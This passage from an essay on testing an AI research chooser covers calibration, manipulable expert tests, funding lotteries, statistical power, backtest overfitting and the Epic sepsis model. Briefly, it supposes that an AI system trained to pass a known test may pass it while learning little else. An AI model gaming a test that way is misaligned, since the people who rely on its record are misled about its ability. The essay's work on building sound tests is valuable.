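A supplier might advertise that its chooser is calibrated. Calibration is useful because a laboratory that can trust a stated probability of 70% can weigh it against the project's cost. But it is little evidence that the chooser can tell good projects from bad ones.

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, give the example of a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one. Another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, because it does rain on half the days to which the second gives 50%. Their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. Foster and Hart use a standard way of splitting the score to show where the difference comes from:

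BS = K + R

K and R are both calculated by grouping the forecasts that stated the same probability. K, the calibration score, is the squared gap between that probability and how often the event occurred in the group, averaged over all the forecasts. R, the refinement score, measures how mixed the outcomes are within each group, averaged the same way. The forecaster who always says 50% has a K of 0 but an R of 0.25, because wet and dry days all land in one group. A third forecaster says 75% before every wet day and 25% before every dry one. They are badly calibrated, with a K of 0.0625, but their R is 0, so their Brier score is much better than that of the calibrated forecaster who always says 50%.

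Poor calibration is also easier to repair than poor sorting. Once it is clear that every 75% means rain, anyone can replace it with 100%. Foster and Hart prove that a simple routine can make such corrections as the results come in, by replacing each stated probability with how often the event happened on earlier occasions when the forecaster stated it. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least K. AI developers also make such corrections. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* uses a statistical method called Platt scaling to adjust its system's forecasts. The adjustment makes the probabilities more useful, but a buyer who sees only the good calibration can't tell how informative the system's forecasts were beforehand.

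Always stating the average keeps a forecaster calibrated only if the average doesn't change. But Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can become calibrated over time on any sequence of outcomes, even one that an opponent picks to make the forecaster fail.

The forecaster has to use chance. If the method were fixed, the opponent could work out the next forecast, then produce a success whenever it was below 50% and a failure otherwise. One of the simpler methods that avoid this, which Foster and Hart call forecast hedging, works roughly as follows. The forecaster uses only round figures, such as 40% and 50%, and keeps a tally for each. Suppose the tallies look like this:

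- The forecaster has said 40% on 20 occasions, which should have brought 8 successes. There were 10, so 40% has been too low.
- The forecaster has said 50% on 20 occasions, which should have brought 10 successes. There were 7, so 50% has been too high.

The forecaster now says 40% with probability 3/5 and 50% with probability 2/5. A success would make the first tally worse and the second better, and a failure would do the reverse. With these weights, the two effects nearly cancel on average, whichever outcome the opponent picks, and the remainder shrinks as the round figures get closer together. The forecaster can always find either such a pair of neighbouring figures or a single figure whose tally is exactly right, because 0% can never be too high and 100% can never be too low.

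This routine requires no knowledge of batteries. It does need a long run of forecasts with prompt results, and an opponent who can't see the random draw before choosing the outcome. A research chooser gets few results and waits a long time for them, so the routine would suit it poorly. But the proof still shows that calibration doesn't guarantee knowledge.

A cleverer test doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (2008), Olszewski and Sandroni describe a tester, Alice, and a self-declared expert, Bob, who gives her a complete theory of how the outcomes arise. Alice can use any test that would very probably pass someone who gave her the true theory. Earlier work had shown that an ignorant expert could pass particular classes of test. Olszewski and Sandroni proved that, for any such test and any number of periods fixed in advance, an ignorant Bob can pick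 his theory at random in a way that very probably keeps him from failing within that time, whatever the outcomes.

In this argument, the test is a game between Bob and nature. If Bob knew which process nature was using, he could pass by announcing it, because Alice's test has to accept the truth. A minimax theorem shows that in games of this kind, a player who must move first can do practically as well by choosing a suitable random mixture of moves as by waiting to see the opponent's move. Bob therefore has one mixture that works against every process.

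The result holds only if Bob knows the test, the amount of data is limited, and Alice is willing to consider a broad enough set of theories, such as all of them. If she can rule some out from the start, she may be able to catch Bob, but she then risks rejecting a true expert whose theory she excluded.

This doesn't mean that AI choosers are bluffing, but a developer who trains a system to pass a known test may end up with one that has learned little else, even if nobody intends to deceive. The theorems concern tests with a pass mark that a true expert is almost sure to reach. Foster and Hart recommend judging expertise by the Brier score instead, because no trick can force that score down to zero. If success is a coin toss, nobody can score better than about 0.25 in the long run. If there are patterns, people who recognise them can score better than people who don't.

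### Making a test harder to pass by bluffing

Comparing forecasters with each other gives the tester much more power. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposes a test called cross-calibration, which checks each forecaster separately for every combination of forecasts. Suppose the system gave each of 50 candidates a 70% chance of success, the experts gave each a 40% chance, and 34 succeeded. The success rate is 68%, so the experts were wrong about this group. They might still be calibrated overall, if the other candidates they put at 40% succeeded less often. Ordinary calibration would then miss the mistake, but cross-calibration would catch it because it checks this group separately, and the group's success rate can't be close to both 40% and 70%.

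Feinberg and Stewart prove that someone who knows the true probabilities will pass this test whatever the other forecasters do. An ignorant forecaster tested alongside such an expert will fail, except under a set of possible processes that is small in a technical sense. If all the forecasters are ignorant, all but one of them will fail a stricter version of the test on most sequences of outcomes.

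That last result assumes that the forecasters make their random choices independently. If they coordinate, they can act as one forecaster and all pass the test. Two AI choosers built on the same underlying model might come close to this without colluding, since their forecasts would rarely differ, and forecasts that always match add no information to the test. The human experts are probably a better second opinion than another copy of the system.

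Cross-calibration also needs many cases of each combination, and with forty choices most combinations would occur once or twice. Feinberg and Stewart discuss a rival test by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein that is easier to apply to a short record. It multiplies the probabilities that each forecaster gave to what happened. For the five candidates in the table, the system gets 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.104 and the experts get 0.050. Someone who first thought the two sets of forecasts equally likely to be the true one should now favour the system's by about two to one. The product is the logarithmic score in another form, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. But the test only ranks forecasters, so the better of two ignorant ones would still win.

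Another remedy is to ask for forecasts that depend on results nobody has seen yet. Before work on a cell begins, the laboratory could ask for the chance that it passes a 50-charge test, then the chance that it passes a heat test if it passed the first test, and the chance if it failed. A third test would need four more probabilities, one for each combination of earlier results, making seven in all. Only three of the seven can be checked against results, but the tester can examine the rest as well. The tester might question a chooser that gives the same chance of passing the heat test whatever happened in the first test.

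*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (2008), also by Olszewski and Sandroni, shows that this kind of information is essential. Tests that an ignorant expert can't pass exist, but they must use forecasts conditional on data that nobody has observed when the tester rejects the expert. Asking each period for a forecast of only the next result isn't enough. In *A nonmanipulable test* (2009), the same pair construct a test that strategic experts can't be sure of passing. Even this test can't guarantee that Bob will be exposed by a set deadline, because their result about surviving any fixed number of periods applies to it too.

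### The projects nobody funded

Forecasters are easier to score than research choosers because the outcomes of most forecasting questions become known whatever the forecaster predicts. A chooser's record usually lacks the results of the projects it rejected. If 65% of its picks succeed, the chooser may be excellent, or the rejected projects might have succeeded just as often.

A research chooser makes conditional forecasts, such as the probability that a project will succeed if the laboratory funds it. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The forecasting experts consulted for the post expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

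The post also distinguishes conditional forecasts from causal ones, much as London did with the pneumonia model. If the laboratory funds long shots only in years when it can also afford better equipment, their success is a poor guide to how a long shot would do in an ordinary year.

Wen, Si and colleagues avoided the missing results by having researchers build and test both ideas in every pair. Where that costs too much, the laboratory can choose some of the rejected projects by lottery and fund them, so that which ones get funded doesn't depend on how good they are or what kind of year it is.

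The laboratory can give some projects better odds of funding than others if it records the odds. Suppose that, out of 100 proposals, the system picks 20 and the experts pick 20, with 10 on both lists. The laboratory funds all of the system's picks. It then funds a random half of the 10 that only the experts picked, because their results are the most informative about whether the system or the experts choose better, and a random tenth of the 70 that neither picked.

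| Who picked it | Proposals | Chance of funding | Funded | Succeeded | Each success counts as | Estimated successes if all had money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 10 | 1 | 10 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| System only | 10 | 1 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Experts only | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Neither | 70 | 0.1 | 7 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | | 32 | 18 | | 39 |

A project that had one chance in ten of getting money stands in for ten like it, so each success in that group counts ten times. In general, if project i had a chance πᵢ of funding, the estimated success rate for N projects is

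(1/N) × the sum of oᵢ/πᵢ over the funded projects

Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. The estimate is right on average because project i enters the sum with probability πᵢ and gets weight 1/πᵢ when it does, so the probability and the weight cancel.

Of the 32 funded projects, 18 (56%) succeeded, but the weighted estimate for all proposals is 39%. The system's picks succeeded 65% of the time (13 of 20), so it does much better than a random draw. It has hardly any lead over the experts, whose list has an estimated success rate of 60% (6 + 6 of 20). Without the lottery, the laboratory would have had no estimate for half of the experts' list.

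These estimates are rough. One more success among the seven projects that nobody wanted would have added 10 to the estimated total. How many projects a verdict needs is a separate question. Lowering the lottery's odds means running fewer projects but makes each result noisier, which is a reason to use more of the lottery's draws on projects the choosers disagree about.

Every rejected project needs some chance of funding in the lottery, because weighting the results can't make up for a kind of project that is never funded. A laboratory that keeps dangerous proposals out of the lottery, as it should, can't learn from it how they would have done. The staff shouldn't know which projects came from the lottery, or they may put less effort into them and make the chooser look better than it is. Following up rejected projects that found money elsewhere is a weaker substitute for the lottery, since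 another funder probably chose the better ones.

With a fixed budget, the lottery means giving up some of the system's picks. In the example, an estimated 26 of the 80 proposals that the system rejected, or 32.5%, would have succeeded. If the laboratory had money for only 20 projects and gave two of the places to rejects drawn with equal odds, it would expect to lose 2 × (0.65 − 0.325) = 0.65 successes per round. The loss would be smaller if the laboratory dropped the two picks that the system rated least likely to succeed.

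## Telling skill from luck

The smaller the system's advantage, the more results the battery laboratory needs to tell it from luck. Even a tiny advantage can be convincing if there are enough results, and the best example comes from trading.

### The Medallion fund

Medallion is a hedge fund run by Renaissance Technologies, which the mathematician Jim Simons founded in 1982. The fund holds thousands of short-term positions at a time, betting that some prices will rise and others will fall, and the firm keeps its methods secret. According to the journalist Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 book, *The Man Who Solved the Market*, Medallion's returns averaged 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, without a losing year. A separate press reconstruction, Financial Advisor's *Is Trump Backer Robert Mercer a Billionaire?*, put the average after fees at about 40%.

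The finance professor Bradford Cornell tried to explain these figures and couldn't. As Whyte (2020), in *Famed Medallion Fund “Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit,” Professor Claims*, reports, he calculated that $100 left in the fund from the start would have grown to about $399 million, against $1,910 in the stock market. Even an investor who always knew a month ahead whether shares would beat government bills would have ended with only $331,288. (Nobody could really have made the $399 million, because the fund pays out its profits to stay at around $10 billion.)

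Campbell Harvey, another finance professor, suggested that Medallion trades very cheaply, protects its secrets by keeping its staff, and limits how much money it takes on. That might explain how the fund kept its advantage, but not why any particular trade was a good one. People inside the firm may know why, but outsiders have only the track record to judge by, as the battery experts do with their system.

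Medallion's 31 winning years in a row are weaker evidence of skill than they seem. An unskilled fund that rises and falls with the stock market, with a 75% chance of a gain each year, has a 0.75³¹ chance of 31 gains in a row, or about 1 in 7,500, and there are thousands of funds. Luck is a much less plausible explanation for returns as large as Medallion's, earned over so many trades. Robert Mercer, a former co-chief executive, allegedly told a friend that the fund was right on 50.75% of its millions of trades, and that "you can make billions that way". The remark is third-hand, but an edge that small can earn billions over millions of trades.

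### How many choices a test needs

Suppose a chooser is right with probability p on each choice, and the choices are independent. We want a test that an unskilled chooser, with a p of 50%, passes only 5% of the time, and that a skilled one passes 80% of the time. The number of choices it takes is roughly

n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

The two constants come from the bell curve, where 5% of values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean and 80% lie below the point 0.84 standard deviations above it.

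| True hit rate | Choices needed to tell it from 50% |
|---|---|
| 50.75% | about 27,500 |
| 55% | about 620 |
| 60% | about 150 |
| 65% | about 67 |

Halving the advantage roughly quadruples the number of choices needed to tell skill from luck. A fund that makes millions of trades will pass 27,500 fairly soon, even allowing for the tendency of trades in similar shares to win and lose together, but a laboratory that makes ten choices a year would need 2,750 years.

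The battery system's advantage looks much larger, but forty shortlists are still too few to confirm it. A coin would score 26 or more out of 40 only about 4% of the time. However, the laboratory wants to know whether the system beats its experts, and their 20 out of 40 is also partly luck. Only shortlists on which one pick succeeded and the other failed can show which is better. Suppose there were 18 of these, of which the system won 12 and the experts 6. If the two were equally good, the system would win at least 12 of the 18 about 12% of the time. To have an 80% chance of confirming an advantage of this size, the laboratory would need about 120 shortlists in all.

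So the first premise of the argument for deference, that the record beats the baseline, remains unproven by the usual standard. The laboratory can still give the record some weight. It has to pick one of the two projects, and if they cost the same and carry the same risks, 12 wins to 6 is a reason to lean towards the system's choice, though a poor reason to dismiss the experts.

Published tests can be underpowered too. When Wen, Si and colleagues had researchers settle 33 comparisons between research ideas, a system needed 22 right answers to beat chance at the 5% level. To have an 80% chance of reaching 22, it would have needed a true accuracy of about 72%. A system that was right 60% of the time would probably fail this test, even though it would be very useful.

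Passing the test doesn't make a chooser 95% likely to be skilled, either. Suppose 50 of 1,000 choosers are skilled. About 40 of them pass, but so do about 48 of the other 950, by luck, so fewer than half of those that pass are skilled. *Sharpe Ratio Inference* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, 2026) lists this misreading among five recurring errors in how investors judge skill. Another is ignoring how likely a test is to detect skill when it exists.

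### The Sharpe ratio and the length of a record

Investors can't usually count hits, because some trades gain much more than others lose. They use the Sharpe ratio, which compares a fund's average return with how much the return varies:

SR = (μ / σ) × √q

Here μ is the average return per period above what a safe asset such as a government bond pays, σ is the standard deviation of those returns, and q is the number of periods in a year. A fund that beats bonds by 10% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 20%, has a ratio of 0.5.

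The average of y years of returns has a standard error of about σ/√y, so the number of standard errors between the average and zero is

t = SR × √y

A t-statistic of 2 is a common standard for a single test. A fund with a ratio of 0.5 needs 16 years to reach it, since 0.5 × √16 = 2, while a fund with a ratio of 2 needs one year.

This shows why the number of trades matters so much to Medallion. If every trade wins or loses the same amount, being right 50.75% of the time earns an average of 1.5% of that amount, with a standard deviation of almost 100%. A fund that makes n independent trades a year then has a Sharpe ratio of about 0.015√n. With 1,000 trades a year, the ratio is 0.47 and the fund needs about 18 years to reach a t-statistic of 2, while an equally skilled fund with 100,000 trades a year has a ratio of 4.7 and needs about nine weeks. The calculation assumes bets of equal size,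 and Harvey thinks Medallion's bets are in fact small and similar in size.

Real returns are often lopsided, and that makes a record less informative. Bailey and López de Prado, in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, worked out how long a record has to be once this is taken into account. Their minimum track record length, in periods, is

MinTRL = 1 + [1 − γ₃SR + ((γ₄ − 1)/4)SR²] × [z / (SR − SR\*)]²

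In this formula, SR is the ratio per period, without the √q, and SR\* is the ratio the fund has to beat. For 95% confidence, z is 1.645. Skewness, γ₃, is negative when large losses are more common than large gains. Kurtosis, γ₄, is 3 for a bell curve and higher when extreme results are more common.

In *The Sharp Razor*, López de Prado (2017) gives the example of a fund with two years of monthly returns and an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.59. If the returns followed a bell curve, 16 months would be enough to show that the true ratio was above zero. But the fund's skewness was −2.4 and its kurtosis 10.2, which raises the requirement to 35 months, and the fund had only 24. An unskilled manager can also copy a skilled one's steady returns for years by accepting a small chance of ruin, and this calculation can't correct for a disaster that hasn't happened yet.

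The length also depends heavily on SR\*. One hedge-fund index in López de Prado's tables had a ratio of 0.506. Showing that it was above zero would take about 11 years of similar returns, but showing that it was above 0.5 would take more than 77,000. The same difficulty arises if a research chooser is only slightly better than the experts it would replace. The laboratory will then never find out which is better, but it loses little by choosing wrongly.

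### The best of many choosers

The discussion so far has assumed a single chooser, picked before anyone saw its results. In practice, a laboratory is more likely to hear about a system because it did well.

Suppose 20 developers each build a chooser with no skill at all, and test it on 50 choices between two projects. Each should get about 25 right, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points. The best of 20 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the middle, so the best chooser will score about

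50% + 1.87 × 7.07% = 63%

Its developer could truthfully advertise that figure. More choosers push it up, while more choices per chooser bring it down:

| Unskilled choosers | Best score over 50 choices | Over 500 | Over 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61% | 53% | 51% |
| 20 | 63% | 54% | 51% |
| 100 | 68% | 56% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 73% | 57% | 52% |

These are averages, so results from luck alone will often be higher. A single chooser must get 32 of 50 choices right (64%) to pass a test at the 5% level. If the laboratory wants at most a 5% chance that any of 20 unskilled choosers passes, it must require 36 (72%).

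The 20 choosers could also be 20 versions of one system. Traders call this problem backtest overfitting. A backtest runs a strategy on old prices to see what it would have earned, and a computer can try thousands of variations and keep the best. *Backtest overfitting in financial markets* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2016) demonstrates the problem with random prices. The program tried about 20,000 combinations of the day of the month to buy or sell, how long to hold, how large a loss to tolerate, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best combination had a Sharpe ratio of 1.59 on the prices used to select it and −0.18 on the next stretch of random prices.

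It doesn't take anything like 20,000 attempts. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculated that with one year of data, the best of only 10 worthless strategies will have an expected ratio of 1.57. With five years of data, 45 attempts are enough for the best to reach an expected ratio of 1. They give a rough upper limit on the years of data needed to keep the expected best of N worthless strategies down to a ratio of SR:

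years < 2 ln N / SR²

Holding back some of the data for a final test helps less than it seems, because a developer can try one strategy after another on the held-back data too. Bailey and colleagues praise the researchers Leinweber and Sisk, who announced a strategy at a conference and said they would publish its results six months later. They couldn't have fitted the strategy to prices that didn't exist yet. The laboratory gets the same protection by recording each prediction before work starts.

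When no fresh data is available, investors can raise the bar to allow for the number of attempts. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a way to do it. First work out SR₀, the ratio that the best of N worthless strategies would be expected to reach over T periods:

SR₀ ≈ √V × [(1 − γ)Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γΦ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))]

V is the variance of an estimated Sharpe ratio, roughly 1/(T − 1) for a worthless strategy. Φ⁻¹(x) is the point on the bell curve with a share x of the curve below it, e is about 2.718, and γ is a constant, about 0.577. The deflated Sharpe ratio then tests the strategy against SR₀ instead of zero:

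DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀)√(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃SR + ((γ₄ − 1)/4)SR²)]

Φ turns the result into a figure between 0 and 1, and a value above 0.95 corresponds to passing at the 5% level.

*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), a paper on trading models, shows how high the bar can get. Its researchers logged everything they tried, which came to 545 trials by the time they tested their main strategies on 139 days of returns. By luck alone, the best of 545 trials is expected to be about 3.1 standard errors above zero. One standard error was about 0.085, so SR₀ was 0.26 per day. That is an annual ratio above 4, and none of the strategies came close to it.

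The correction depends on an honest count of the versions tried, which the person selling the strategy usually controls. Bailey and colleagues complain that analysts rarely disclose this number. It also isn't obvious what to count, because two nearly identical versions aren't two separate chances to be lucky. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) uses an estimate of the number of independent trials instead of the total.

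A developer of research choosers can easily run hundreds of trials, since every prompt, model version and training run tested on the same archive of old projects counts as a trial. The laboratory should ask how many there were. If the developer can't say, the simplest remedy is to ignore the advertised score and test that system alone on new shortlists. The new test involves only one chooser, and any luck it had on the old projects won't carry over.

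### Why research records are weaker

Trading funds have many bets of similar size and get the results quickly. Research groups make few choices, and those choices are often related. Suppose the laboratory's forty shortlists came in eight groups of five, and each group concerned one family of chemicals. If the family turned out to work, most of the picks in that group would succeed together. Statisticians allow for this by shrinking the sample:

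effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.3, forty picks are worth about 18 independent ones.

The payoffs are also very uneven. Citations are a crude measure of value, but a few papers get thousands of them while most get hardly any. Such a distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme cases make up much of the total.

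Suppose 1% of research directions yield nearly all the value. A chooser that picks 50 directions at random has a 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, chance of missing all the valuable ones. A chooser three times as good, with a 3% chance of success on each pick, still has a 22% chance of missing them all. Finding exactly one is almost no help in telling the two apart, because the random chooser does that 31% of the time and the better one 34%. To distinguish them by the same 5% and 80% standards as before, a laboratory would need to try about 260 directions, and few laboratories start that many in a generation.

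An ordinary hit rate can even rank the worse chooser higher. Say a modest success is worth 1 and a breakthrough is worth 1,000. A cautious chooser has modest successes 65% of the time and never finds a breakthrough, so its picks are worth 0.65 on average. A bolder one has modest successes only 50% of the time but finds a breakthrough 1% of the time, so its picks average 10.5. After 50 choices, there is a 60% chance that the bolder chooser has found no breakthrough, in which case the cautious one will almost certainly look better.

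The laboratory recorded only whether each cell met its target in the forty trials, so the results can't show which kind of chooser it has. They can still support using the system to find cells that meet targets, which may be all the laboratory wants.

### Whether successful scientists keep succeeding

Scientists leave long publication records, which provide a large body of evidence on people who choose research. In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), Sinatra, Wang and colleagues reconstructed thousands of careers in seven disciplines and counted the citations each paper received in its first ten years. They found that a scientist's most cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. For example, the physicist Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first published paper, while the chemist John Fenn won his for work he published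 late in his career, after Yale had forced him to retire.

This looks like a lottery in which scientists who publish more hold more tickets. Sinatra and colleagues tested that idea with a model in which every paper's citations come from the same distribution, whoever wrote it. It got the timing right, but it failed to reproduce how far scientists differ from each other. They therefore added a number, Q, that is fixed for each scientist:

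citations = Q × p

Here p is the project's potential, which the model treats as luck, and Q is how much the scientist makes of it. Taking logarithms turns their product into a sum, so the variation in results splits into two parts. The variance was 0.93 for log p and 0.21 for log Q. Lasting differences between scientists therefore account for 0.21/(0.21 + 0.93), or 18%, of the variation between papers, and luck accounts for the rest.

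The two variances also show how much a record is worth. If we average the log citations of n papers by each scientist, the share of the variation between scientists that comes from Q is

0.21 / (0.21 + 0.93/n)

This is 69% for 10 papers and 92% for 50, which fits Williams's statement in *Predicting Scientific Success* that as few as 10 papers are enough to determine Q. But knowing Q fairly well doesn't tell us much about how the next paper will do. If the model is right, a scientist's last 10 papers predict only about 13% of the variation in the next one, and about 48% in the average of the next 10.

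With a similar split, the battery system's record would be a better reason for following its next ten shortlists than for committing the whole laboratory to one solid cell.

The model does not rule out research taste, even though it assumes every scientist draws projects from the same distribution of potential. Citations only measure the product of Q and p, so a scientist who consistently chose better projects would get a higher Q, as would one who chose at random but wrote well.

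Critics doubt that Q measures ability. The Scholarly Kitchen (2016), a blog about academic publishing, objected that researchers who start at a top institution tend to remain advantaged, which would keep their Q stable regardless of their talent. The model leaves out institution, field and gender. Albert-László Barabási, the paper's senior author, said in an interview that he did not understand where Q came from.

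Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, showed that something like Q can appear even when all scientists are equally able. His earlier work on repeated misprints suggested that authors copy about 80% of their citations from other papers' reference lists. In his simulation, 1,000 equally able scientists publish 25 papers each, and the first citations fall at random. After that, authors mostly copy earlier citations, and are more likely to copy one if the cited scientist already has many, so a scientist who is lucky at the start keeps gaining. In more than half of his runs, at least one scientist had three or more of the 25 most cited papers. If those 25 papers were distributed among the scientists at random, the chance of that would be about 0.2%.

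Simkin also found that Sinatra and colleagues had miscalculated one of the curves for their lottery model. After the correction, their Q model still fits better than the lottery model, but by much less. Simkin's simulation shows only that luck could produce lasting differences. He also counts 27% of the winners of the Abel Prize, a top award in mathematics, among the most cited 1% or so of mathematicians, which he says couldn't happen if citation were completely random.

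An AI chooser could benefit from the same feedback if its later picks get the best engineers because of its good record. Short trials with a fixed budget and target, like the laboratory's forty trials, largely avoid this, but multi-year projects may not.

Past success also looks more predictive than it is when the measure of future success includes it. The h-index is the largest number h such that a scientist has h papers with at least h citations each. A model that predicted neuroscientists' future h-index appeared to explain 66% of the variation, but the h-index can't fall, so the future value includes the present one. According to Nature's *Divinations of academic success may be flawed*, one critic compared this to predicting a child's height next year from the height this year, which works well even without any information about growth. *On the Predictability of Future Impact in Science*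 (2013) recommends predicting citations to future papers separately from future citations to existing ones.

The laboratory would make the same mistake by watching the system's running hit rate. If 5 of its next 10 picks succeeded, the running rate would slip from 65% to 62%, while the rate for the new picks would be 50%. Ten picks are too few to prove that the system has got worse, but if it has, counting the new picks separately will show it much sooner.

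## Checking that the record still applies

Ruling out luck would establish that the battery system was good at the choices it has already made. The laboratory then has to ask whether the next choices are of the same kind. If its projects fall into a few fields, the hit rate it should expect is

h = q₁h₁ + q₂h₂ + …

where q₁ is the share of the coming choices that belong to field 1, and h₁ is the system's hit rate in that field. An old average can mislead because the shares have changed, which statisticians call covariate shift, or because the rates have changed, which they call concept shift. Say the system picks well among additives and badly among coatings. If the laboratory turns from additives to coatings, only the shares change, and it can work out a new average from the old rates. If a supplier starts selling purer ingredients and the additives stop making a difference, the rate for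 additives changes, and the laboratory needs new results.

Either kind of shift can begin in the world, in what people use the chooser for, or in the chooser itself.

### Changes in the world

*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) gives everyday examples from medicine. A hospital replaces its record-keeping software, and the same information reaches a diagnostic model in a different format. Wealthier people move into a poor district and bring different illnesses. A celebrity announces a rare diagnosis, and many more people ask their doctors about it.

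In the week of 6 August 2007, a number of hedge funds that picked shares by computer suffered unprecedented losses, although there had been no major market news. These funds bought the shares their models ranked highly and bet against those ranked poorly, so a fall in the whole market should have had little effect on them. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, suggested that somebody had hurriedly sold off one or more large portfolios of this kind, probably a firm with several strategies that had to raise cash or cut its risks. The sales moved prices against other funds with similar holdings and put pressure on them too. CXO Advisory's summary of the research, *No Fire Exit at the Overcrowded Hedge Fund Party?*, puts the losses for the month at 5% to 30%.

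A similar shock in 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management fell and upset the credit markets, did not affect funds of this type, according to the finance magazine CFO. By 2007, many more firms ran several strategies side by side. Lo told the magazine that this had raised the correlations between funds, because a firm that loses money on one strategy may cut back its others. A fund that had traded since 1998 could truthfully have said that it had come through a credit crisis, but its own results contained no information about how other firms' holdings had changed since then.

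The damage was also brief. A second, 2008 paper titled *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* simulated a simple strategy of buying when others want to sell and selling when they want to buy. The strategy lost money that week but made money before and after. An investor who concluded from the losses that it had stopped working would have been wrong.

Quantitative funds have had more bad spells lately. Many lost money steadily in the summer of 2025, as shares they had bet against kept rising. According to CNA's *AI selloff drives quant funds' worst performance since August* (2026), funds that trade by algorithm were up 14.4% for the year on 22 June 2026 but 10.8% about two weeks later. The Business Times' *DeepSeek founder's fund slumps 16% as AI rout hits China quants* (2026) reports that a fund at High-Flyer, the Chinese firm of DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng, lost 15.7% in the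 week to 17 July. The fund had beaten its index by an average of 24 percentage points a year for almost eight years.

The index fell by more than 12% in the same week, so the fund trailed it by less than 4 points, which is small compared with eight years of results. A slower change may matter more. In the first half of 2026, Chinese quantitative funds beat the market by only 3.5% on average, over 10 points less than a year earlier, because AI shares rose so fast that diversified portfolios struggled to keep up.

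Another Chinese firm, HanTak, told its investors that several signals in its models had fallen together in July, though they had previously offset one another. A fund's steady returns may depend on its signals failing at different times, and a track record from such a period is little help in predicting when they will fail together.

"Quantitative fund" is also too broad a category to be very useful. In October 2026, funds that bet on price trends had their worst week in two years, according to Hedgeweek's *Trend-following hedge funds suffer worst week since 2024 amid tech sell-off*. Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses* reports that Renaissance made 6% that month while most of its large rivals lost money.

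### Changes in the use

Renaissance doesn't let outsiders invest in Medallion, but it sells them other funds. In 2020, according to press reports, Medallion gained about 76% while the largest of the other funds lost roughly a fifth of its value. Renaissance ran both by computer model, but the outsiders' fund holds its shares much longer and has handled far more money, so it can't rely on the small, quick price movements that Medallion trades on. Anyone who bought that fund because of Medallion's record was relying on thirty years of evidence about a different kind of trading.

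The outside fund now has its own long but more ordinary record. News Anyway's *Quant Hedge Funds July Outperformance Laid Bare as Rivals Stumble* (2026) reports that it gained 9.2% in July 2026, turning a loss of about 4% over the previous six months into a gain of 4.5% for the year.

The best-documented case of a track record that no longer applied after a change of use comes from hospitals. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to more than half of US hospitals, released a model that regularly recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic had built it using data from over 400,000 hospital visits at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction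 Model*.

The usual measure for such a model is how often it gives a higher score to a patient who gets sepsis than to one who doesn't. Guessing would achieve 50%. Epic reported 76% to 83%.

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published an outside check based on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. They got 63%. At the alert level they examined, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. It still raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those involved sepsis. The model did catch 183 cases in which doctors had not given antibiotics in time, which is the help a hospital would hope for, but these were just 7% of all the sepsis cases.

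University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* traces the gap to two decisions in the model's development. Epic identified past cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and dated the start of sepsis from when a doctor acted, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab tests. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the two groups had defined sepsis and its timing differently. Epic had measured how well the model predicted which cases doctors would recognise, while hospitals needed help with the patients doctors might overlook.

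University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports a later study of 77,000 patients, in which the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted its predictions from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62% for predictions made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood. The researchers suspect that the model's predictions relied on tests and treatments that doctors had ordered because they already suspected sepsis.

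As with the pneumonia model, reading the weights might have helped. The first version was a logistic regression, a weighted sum whose inputs included antibiotics. A doctor who saw that might have asked at once whether the model was only detecting patients already on treatment.

Epic has since replaced the model with a second version, from 2022, which combines many decision trees and is therefore harder to interpret. Hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems.

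| Version and test | Share of pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| First version, Epic's figures | 76–83% |
| First version, Michigan, 2021 study | 63% |
| First version, Michigan, before a blood culture order | 53% |
| First version, four health systems | 65–84% |
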